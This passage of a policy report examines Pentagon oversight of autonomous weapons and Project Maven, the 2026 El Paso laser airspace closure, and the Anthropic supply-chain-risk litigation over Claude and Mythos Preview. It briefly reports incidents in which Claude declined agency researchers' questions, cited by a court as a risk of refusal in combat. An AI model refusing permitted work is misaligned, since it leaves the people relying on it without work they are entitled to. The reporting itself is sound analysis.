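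Suppose the tests took place in open desert, and a commander wants to use the munition in woodland where an allied army drives the same model of tank. If the Army adapts the munition for conditions substantially different from those the officials approved, the munition has to go through both reviews again. The first person to judge whether woodland is different enough will probably work for the service that wants the weapon.

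The Army could also avoid senior review by declaring that an operator will select every tank, because the rules depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, not on everything the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander would need senior approval to use the autonomous mode, but switching to it might take only a change of settings. The approval requirement is therefore a weaker safeguard than the removable core of an early atomic bomb.

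The directive is also vague about how safe the munition has to be. It requires only that the risk of hitting unintended targets fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The research under secretary must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, but the directive gives no figure comparable to the one-in-a-million standard for nuclear weapons.

### Who decides that a review is needed

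The service that develops a weapon normally makes the first judgment about whether the weapon needs senior review. Pentagon purchasing rules are supposed to make the service document any exemption it relies on. The service can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice but does not have to. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about which person or agency decides when a review is required.

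The Pentagon may have rarely used the review in its first years. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it for those that did. When asked about the review in January 2023, a Pentagon official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has stopped any dangerous weapons or delayed any useful ones.

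### Project Maven's three homes

The directive probably does not cover Project Maven, the military's image-analysis and targeting software, because Maven suggests targets to people and is not itself a weapon. A wrong suggestion can still lead to deaths if the person who receives it trusts it too much.

Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a small team under the Pentagon's intelligence office. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the team wanted software to pick out vehicles and people. The team had its own money and senior backing, and could retrain the software within days if it performed badly in the field. But the people building the software also did much of its evaluation. The team's control was incomplete, since Google, an early contractor, responded to employee protests by announcing in 2018 that it would not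 renew its contract.

In 2022 the Pentagon began dividing up Project Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, was to receive the image-recognition work, including the labelled pictures, the algorithms and the means of testing them. Much of the rest went to the Pentagon's new AI office. In October an official said that Congress was holding up the transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In late 2023 the NGA's part became a "program of record", with an established place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. The agency now had steadier funding and could alter the algorithms, but it was also testing software that its own analysts relied on.

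By then the name also covered the Maven Smart System, whose main software integrator is Palantir. Users can identify a target, compare ways of attacking it and follow the result on one screen. In March 2026, according to press reports, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of Maven to move from the NGA to the AI office within 30 days. He also made the system a program of record and put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir.

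The move weakened the separation between those who own a system and those who test it. Under Directive 3000.09, the AI office issues the guidance on testing AI in autonomous weapons, and it now also oversees Project Maven, one of the military's most widely used AI systems. The office's chief, Cameron Stanley, used to run Maven. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, his position has reported since August 2025 to the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the testing of autonomous weapons during development and is one of the officials who approve them. Stanley's experience should help him find faults in Maven, but he and his superior would both have reasons to play them down.

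It is less clear who may alter the software. If Maven began mistaking ambulances for military trucks, the AI office could demand a correction, but Palantir's engineers might have to write it, and the Army might have to change the contract to pay for it. The president's June memorandum keeps suppliers from disabling a system or materially modifying one on their own, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. This protects commanders from unannounced changes by a supplier, but it could delay an urgent repair if nobody has agreed in advance who can approve one.

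Maven is also becoming harder to switch off. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its newer uses. An official who suspended Maven over a targeting fault might also disrupt some of this work.

In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Experts urged the office to publish as much about its work as it had under its old name, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

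### From Replicator to a new command

Responsibility for attack drones has moved between offices even faster. Hicks announced the Replicator programme in August 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, ran it. Replicator's first choices included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator selects the target. The programme had delivered only hundreds of systems by its deadline, according to press reports. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work later in 2025.

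Hegseth soon reorganised the field again. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that he had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for all unmanned systems. On September 30 he announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to be ready by October 1, 2027. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the preparations, called Project Agincourt.

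Several bodies inherited safety testing from Replicator. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the portfolio manager is responsible for testing during development. A Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare is responsible for training, deployment and operational testing, in which troops try a weapon in realistic conditions. Each body would therefore judge machines that it also had reason to advance. Directive 3000.09 makes the armed services and other Pentagon bodies responsible for testing the weapons they develop, however they buy them.

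Congress could put a similar arrangement into law. A defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a robotic systems command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The National Law Review notes that the president can create a command without new legislation if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a statute.

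A Pentagon memorandum of November 30 provides that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). He could move a good deal of testing and purchasing without a vote, but he could not delegate powers that Congress has withheld from him. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described congressional support for the Autonomous Warfare Command as doubtful.

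### The test offices and the auditors

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because many members did not trust the services to test their own weapons. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. Directive 3000.09 requires the office to set standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and to approve the test plans of major programmes and any others under its oversight. A cheap drone bought in small batches might fall outside that oversight. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to about 46, saying that much of its work was redundant.

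The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found a similar weakness in the group that promotes the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The group had permission in 2023 to fill ten positions but had filled only three by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the audit, which appeared on October 14.

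The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon define the oversight office's responsibilities more clearly and address the staff shortage.

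The audit's sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines came from a memo that lacked the force of a formal Pentagon instruction. Still, the answers about monitoring are concerning because a fault that appears only in the field may go unnoticed. General Nichols feared this kind of gap in 1948. The audit does not show that the gap has hurt anyone or that a dispute between offices caused it.

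### One owner or independent testers

The military's case for a single owner rests mainly on speed. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and each side keeps changing its machines to defeat the other's defences. Announcing the new command, Hegseth argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". An owner with its own money, engineers and operators could also repair a dangerous fault without negotiating with three other offices, which might have sped up the SRAM retrofits.

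Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 28 applies the same reasoning to approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

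Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, since soldiers die when defences arrive late. But an official who has to justify every refusal may approve a doubtful system to avoid the argument.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, urged caution in a letter to Hegseth on June 12. Gallego (2026) worried that a quick rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise human judgment. He warned that autonomous weapons could attack friendly troops and civilians, and that a host country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knew this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

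Some members of Congress want to write limits on autonomous weapons into law, a subject the Pentagon was also disputing with the AI company Anthropic. The Senate committee's bill contains detailed rules for these weapons, while the House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* judged the prospects of the Senate's rules to be uncertain.

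The critics have the better argument about testing, though not necessarily about ownership. One organisation can own the drones and pay for their repair while another tests them, so the military can get most of the speed it wants without letting the owner test its own drones. But an independent tester also needs the power to stop a weapon, which Sandia's engineers lacked. Under Directive 3000.09, the operational test office sits on the working group that advises the approving officials but has no vote on the approval, so those officials can field an autonomous weapon over its objection.

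## Anti-drone lasers on the Texas border: the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the aviation regulator

No agency outside the Pentagon has a vote on its autonomous weapons. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates civilian aircraft that share American airspace with those weapons. The FAA cannot stop the military from having a weapon, but it can close the surrounding airspace to other aircraft. Late on February 10, 2026, it closed the airspace over El Paso, a Texas city of nearly 700,000 people. By most accounts, officers of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security, had fired an Army laser nearby before the FAA finished assessing whether it endangered airliners. Two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone.

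### What the laser does automatically

Reuters identified the weapon as LOCUST, a laser that AeroVironment makes for use against small drones. *This Is The LOCUST Laser That Reportedly Prompted Closing El Paso’s Airspace* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that LOCUST has to hold its beam on a drone long enough to burn a hole in it, so it can attack only one at a time, and that such lasers generally reach no more than a few miles. Radar or radio sensors can point it towards a possible target, which its own cameras then follow.

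The operator decides whether to fire, but each press of the fire button starts a series of automatic checks, and a single failed check blocks the shot. *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026), published by the manufacturer, AeroVironment, lists some of these checks. For example, the laser must have locked on to a target and must point away from protected zones. A separate command system, which tracks nearby aircraft by radar and by the signals they broadcast, can also block the shot.

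A person approves every shot, so the laser is not autonomous, and its automatic checks can only stop it from firing. None of the checks that AeroVironment lists identifies the target's owner. The operator has to tell a smuggler's drone from a balloon or a colleague's aircraft, and operators reportedly got this wrong twice in February. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Paso Airspace Shutdown Is ‘Case Study’ in Complexity of Counter-Drone Ops*, defence researcher Stacie Pettyjohn questioned how much training CBP's officers had received and said military air defence units know these weapons much better.

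### Who may bring down a drone

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one is usually a crime unless a statute allows it. Section 130i of Title 10 lets the Pentagon stop drones that threaten its bases and missions in the United States. It does not let the Pentagon police the skies in general, as Scott Shtofman, a lawyer for a drone industry association, says in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026). A different statute covers Homeland Security and the Justice Department. In December 2025 Congress also gave state and local authorities some power to bring down drones, provided the people who do it are trained and certified.

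Maria Cantwell (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter of March 11 that every federal agency with such powers must coordinate with the FAA. The agencies disagree about what this requires. Mark Ditlevson, the nominee for the Pentagon post that covers homeland defence, told senators on February 26 that the Pentagon had coordinated with the FAA for 14 months and did not need its approval. Senator Duckworth (2026), a former Army helicopter pilot, objected in a letter that section 130i also requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace before the military uses its authority.

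They could both be right, since Duckworth did not claim that the FAA has a veto. But 14 months of talks do not amount to a finished assessment, and the FAA said that the Pentagon had not given it the data to complete one. Cantwell concluded that the first use of the laser "likely violated the law".

### Eight hours without flights

Hegseth had agreed to let CBP, a Homeland Security agency, use the Army's laser, according to an official quoted in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026). Days before the closure, CBP fired it near Fort Bliss, the Army base beside El Paso's airport, without telling the FAA, which is responsible for judging the danger to aircraft.

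The FAA and the Pentagon had arranged to meet on February 20 to discuss the laser's effect on civilian flights. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use it around El Paso sooner. *Flights resume at El Paso airport as FAA lifts temporary closure order* (Dreier, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the FAA said it needed 24 hours to assess the risk and would otherwise have to close the airspace.

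The closure covered the airspace within ten miles of the airport, up to 18,000 feet, for ten days. The FAA cited only "special security reasons". Air traffic controllers had about 30 minutes' notice, according to DroneXL (2026). The New York Times' *The Night the Government Closed the Skies Over El Paso* recounts that one controller began calling medical evacuation services to warn them.

The FAA had not told the White House either. Officials discussed the closure the next morning in the office of Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The FAA lifted it within minutes, about eight hours after it began. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures and delayed about a dozen other flights. The effect on emergency services was probably more serious. Renard Johnson, El Paso's mayor, said that medical evacuations had to go to hospitals roughly 40 miles outside the city and that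 other emergency aircraft could not fly.

The FAA could ground the airliners and air ambulances that the laser might endanger, but it could not stop the laser's use. Waiting 24 hours would have deprived border officers of only one weapon. They were already dealing with about 148 drones a day along the whole southern border, by Homeland Security's count, mostly without lasers. The Pentagon's haste is therefore hard to justify, unless it knew of a specific threat that it has not disclosed.

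The FAA also seems to have gone further than it needed to. It had a good reason to keep aircraft away from a laser it knew too little about, but it could have warned the city and arranged for air ambulances to get through, as it did two weeks later.

When it reopened the airspace, the FAA said there was "no threat to commercial aviation", although it did not finish its safety assessment until April. The statement may still have been true if the laser was no longer in use. Laser Wars' *The US Military’s First Confirmed Laser Kill* cites a New York Times report that the system had been "taken out of commission" after the incident.

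### Conflicting explanations

Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, gave a different reason for the closure on February 11. He wrote that the FAA and the Pentagon had acted against drones from a Mexican cartel and that "the threat has been neutralized". The Pentagon issued a similar statement. Two days later, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, described the use of the laser as a joint mission and said that the government was still working on communication, according to Associated Press' *Laser incident that caused El Paso airspace closure was 'joint agency' mission* (2026). When a reporter asked Duffy on February 20 whether closing the airspace had been a mistake, he said no (Insurance Journal's *Duffy Will Brief Congress Next Week on El Paso Shutdown* (2026)).

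Drones cross the border too often to explain why the FAA closed El Paso's airspace on that particular night. There may well have been cartel drones near the city that week, and one official told CBS News that the government had disabled at least one. HPPR's *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (2026) quotes Tony Gonzales, a Republican congressman whose district runs along 800 miles of the border, as saying of the daily incursions, "It's a Wednesday for us." The planned length of the closure also suggests that the laser was the reason. The closure was due to last ten days, until February 21, the day after the FAA was due to meet the Pentagon, whereas an incursion that was already over would have needed no closure.

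It is less clear whether the FAA was reacting to the shot CBP had already fired, which ABC's sources stressed, or to the military's plans for more, which CNN's sources stressed. Both probably mattered, since the FAA could hardly count on hearing about the next shot if it had not heard about the first. Sources told ABC and CBS that CBP hit a balloon, but the Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the shot hit no target.

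The agencies were more candid in private. At a classified briefing on March 4, leaders of the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the FAA acknowledged serious failures between their agencies, according to Cantwell. Duckworth said FAA head Bryan Bedford had privately said of El Paso that "it was not well coordinated".

### The government shoots down its own drone

On February 25 (the Associated Press gives the 26th), the military shot down a small drone with a laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The drone turned out to belong to CBP, which had launched it without telling the military task force on the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said that the drone had seemed threatening and was in military airspace, with no commercial aircraft nearby.

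The FAA enlarged an existing flight restriction around Fort Hancock and kept it in place until June 24. It did not affect commercial flights. Medical and rescue aircraft could enter if they first contacted the control centre in Albuquerque, which would coordinate with the military.

The FAA had not known enough about the laser in El Paso, while the laser's operators at Fort Hancock had not known about the drone. Further tests of the laser would not have prevented the second mistake, because the weapon did what its operator wanted. A telephone call from CBP might have prevented it, as might a single commander for all the drones and lasers on the border, the remedy General Nichols would have recommended in 1948. That commander would still have needed the FAA to keep airliners out of the way.

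Investigators had found a similar failure to share information after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The Army and the FAA had not shared data about the many close calls around the capital's airport, according to Military Times' *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (2026). Duckworth complained that the Pentagon had nevertheless withdrawn its support in February 2026 for the ROTOR Act, an air safety bill that the Senate had passed unanimously. The bill then failed in the House.

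### The test that came afterwards

On March 7 and 8 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, the FAA and about half a dozen other agencies tested the Army's laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) gives the fullest account. Testers fired from various distances at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground. A task force spokesperson said that firing for up to eight seconds at the laser's maximum effective range did no structural damage. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets, and the laser shut itself off when it picked up the position signals that commercial aircraft transmit.

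The laser also shut down once unexpectedly, because it had detected an aircraft approaching Albuquerque, far beyond its range. This unplanned shutdown is better evidence than the planned trials, but it shows only that the shut-off responds to aircraft that transmit a signal. If a transmitter were broken or switched off, the aircraft's safety would depend on radar or the operator.

The task force did not release the full results, and the fuselage test covers only some of the risks. Molly Campbell, a drone researcher at the Center for a New American Security think tank, had also listed blinded pilots and scrambled electronics among the dangers of anti-drone weapons.

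On April 10 the two agencies announced that they had completed the safety assessment and signed an agreement. They concluded in a joint statement (FAA, 2026) that such lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". Bedford went further and said they presented no increased risk to the flying public. According to Air Force Times, the agreement allows the government to use the laser along the Mexican border. The task force said its framework would apply from the start to other counter-drone systems in the United States.

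The assessment was needed before the first shot but came roughly two months after it. The test took only two days once the administration made it a priority, which suggests the agencies could have held it during their 14 months of talks. In this case the dispute delayed a safety decision, and the delay led directly to the abrupt closure of El Paso's airspace.

The task force declined to release the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FAA can now halt the laser or only has the right to be told about its use. According to the public statement, the Pentagon will "continue to coordinate" with the FAA, which leaves open the question Ditlevson and Duckworth had argued about.

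Secrecy also kept information from Congress. Duckworth said the administration had described the Texas incidents as classified. She asked the inspectors general of the three departments to investigate jointly and to check whether officials had classified too much. In a letter requesting a briefing, House Transportation Committee Democrats complained that they had received "little or no substantive information" about El Paso despite asking repeatedly.

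The military is preparing to use lasers regularly on American soil, according to C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026). Other equipment may raise the same problem. In a letter of August 5, Representative Vasquez (2026) cited preliminary reports that military jamming had played a significant part in a plane crash in New Mexico that killed everyone aboard. If investigators confirm this, the crash would be a much more serious failure than either Texas incident.

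On October 16 the three departments jointly announced a temporary ban on unauthorised drone flights along the border (Lopez, 2026, *New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border*). The ban extends 1.15 miles north of the border and up to 400 feet above the ground (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*). With fewer hobby drones in the air, a laser's operator should find it easier to recognise a smuggler's drone. But the government's own drones can presumably still fly there, so CBP will have to tell the military when it launches one.

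## Claude and Mythos: banned by the Pentagon, used by the NSA

The laser dispute set the Pentagon against other departments, but in 2026 the Pentagon also contradicted itself. It declared the AI company Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and ordered the company's models off military systems. Meanwhile the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was using Anthropic's most powerful model to look for weaknesses in computer networks.

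Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to write and answer questions. When users connect it to other software, Claude can also carry out tasks without a person directing each step, which makes it an autonomous system.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

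The terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because once it had delivered a model for use on military systems, it could not alter the model, shut it down or see what people asked it. The Pentagon and its contractors held and operated Claude, so Anthropic had only a contractual promise about how they would use it.

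In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Unnamed senior officials said Anthropic had first presented 25 pages of restrictions, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The company gave up all but the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

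On February 24 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the new wording. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin later pointed out, the second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

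Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a broad ban on contractors.

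### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that officials who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law. Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon does not dictate how the military may use its missiles. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it means no harm.

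Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to request one. A commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer. Pentagon officials also considered the two limits too vague, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

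Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline to sell its product for uses it judges unsafe. In its legal complaint, quoted in *anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company said it had never tested Claude for either prohibited use and doubted that Claude would work reliably in lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

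Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, and reviewers should want evidence such as a maker's warning that its model is not reliable enough. On surveillance, Anthropic's main objection was that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. That may well be true, but a company can decide only what it will sell, and changing the law for everyone is up to Congress.

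The two arguments are compatible, since Anthropic can refuse to sell a model without limits and the Pentagon can decline to buy on those terms. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The harder question was whether it could also stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Michael argued that it should, because a weapons maker that builds its products with Claude also has to obey Anthropic's terms, so the limits would reach the Pentagon through its suppliers.

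### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on March 3, and the company challenged the designations in two courts on March 9. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems over the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers the same risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Lin temporarily blocked the Title 10 designation on March 26, noting that the government had never before applied that label to an American company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

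In August Lin ruled for Anthropic. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and that Title 10 did not cover an open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might change Claude or shut it off during a military operation. It later relied instead on the risk that the company would tamper with a future version. Testing cannot completely rule out tampering, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose reasoning its users cannot inspect.

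The Pentagon's process for assessing the risk was also defective. Its own regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write the assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Amodei. He dated his four-page memorandum March 2, the first working day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

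The intelligence office might have reached the same conclusion. But it was not bargaining with the company, and Congress and the courts could have given its judgment more weight. Michael's office also helps decide which autonomous weapons the Pentagon may develop, so he had good reason to want a model without Anthropic's limits.

On April 8, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Title 41 order while it considered the challenge to it. The judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

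The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a malicious motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited researchers at one agency whose questions Claude had declined to answer, and an objection Anthropic had raised to a possible military operation. It found that the Pentagon reasonably feared a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. The majority also considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires malicious intent.

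Lin's account makes the two incidents look less serious. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation when talking to a software vendor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These facts are weak evidence for excluding Claude from every Pentagon contract, though they do not show that it would never refuse an order in combat.

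The rulings are legally compatible, because the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Title 10 requires a bad motive, but they conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it acted because the company had refused a contract term.

The practical result favours the Pentagon. The Title 10 designation is under a permanent injunction, but the Title 41 order remains in force. According to Mondaq, a contractor must remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer orders it in writing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could let agencies use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

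On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Former officials, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

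The full court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Which agencies got Mythos Preview

On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered it too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 40 organisations, mainly so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and publicly named only 12 of the organisations.

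Axios' *Scoop* reported in April that the NSA was using the model. It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said that other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. A second Axios *Scoop* reported, again from two unnamed sources, that CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect power plants and banks, had no access. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly testing the model. (CAISI was first called the AI Safety Institute and became CAISSI in autumn 2026.)

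| Date in 2026 | Agency | Access and terms | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April release | Senior officials at several agencies | Briefings from Anthropic | Undisputed court record |
| April | NSA | In use, for purposes not then known | Two unnamed sources, Axios |
| April | CISA | Briefed on the model, but no access | Unnamed Anthropic official on the briefing, two unnamed sources on access, Axios |
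| April | CAISI | Testing the model | Press reports, Axios |
| April | Treasury | Negotiating for access | Axios, without a named source |
| April | NASA | Beginning to use the model | News reports cited by Lin |
| April | The NSA's British counterparts | Access through Britain's AI Security Institute | The British agencies, according to Axios |
| August | NSA | "Experimental" use, to test the American military's defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks | Unnamed officials, The Philadelphia Inquirer |

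No named official in these reports confirmed that the NSA was using Mythos, and the agency did not respond to Axios. But the accounts from April and August agree, and Lin cited news reports of the NSA's use in her order. The closest thing to an official explanation came in May, when Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was handling it because the model could find and patch flaws. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview.

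Other parts of the government also reversed course. On March 2 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. On April 17 he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei to discuss how the government might use Mythos. By then Lin's injunction had suspended Trump's order to the civilian agencies. An unnamed administration official told Axios that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic and that every agency "except War" wanted to. The NSA falls into both groups because it is an intelligence agency within the Pentagon.

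Cyber Command, which shares its leader with the NSA, was more open about its plans. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said on the record that he was "zero percent concerned about politics". In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), he described building systems that could switch between models from any supplier or country. He did not say that Cyber Command was using Mythos.

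### The Air Force order and its reversal

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by September 1. A contractor that failed to comply could lose all its business with the Pentagon. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer had given its own offices 180 days to remove the products, a period that also ended on September 1.

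About a month later the Air Force told the contractors to "stand by". According to a copy of the message seen by The New York Times, they did not "at this time" have to remove Anthropic products that connected to Air Force systems, but the Air Force warned that the outcome of the litigation could change the guidance again. An unnamed Pentagon official called the pause temporary and said the order to remove Anthropic's products across the department was absolute.

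Lin had not yet issued her August ruling, and the D.C. Circuit had let the Title 41 order stand since April. The Air Force may have been waiting for the courts, or it may have found the deadline impractical. Lockheed Martin, one of the companies that received the letter, said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single language model. Most contractors avoided discussing the ban, so the cost of preparing for it is unclear.

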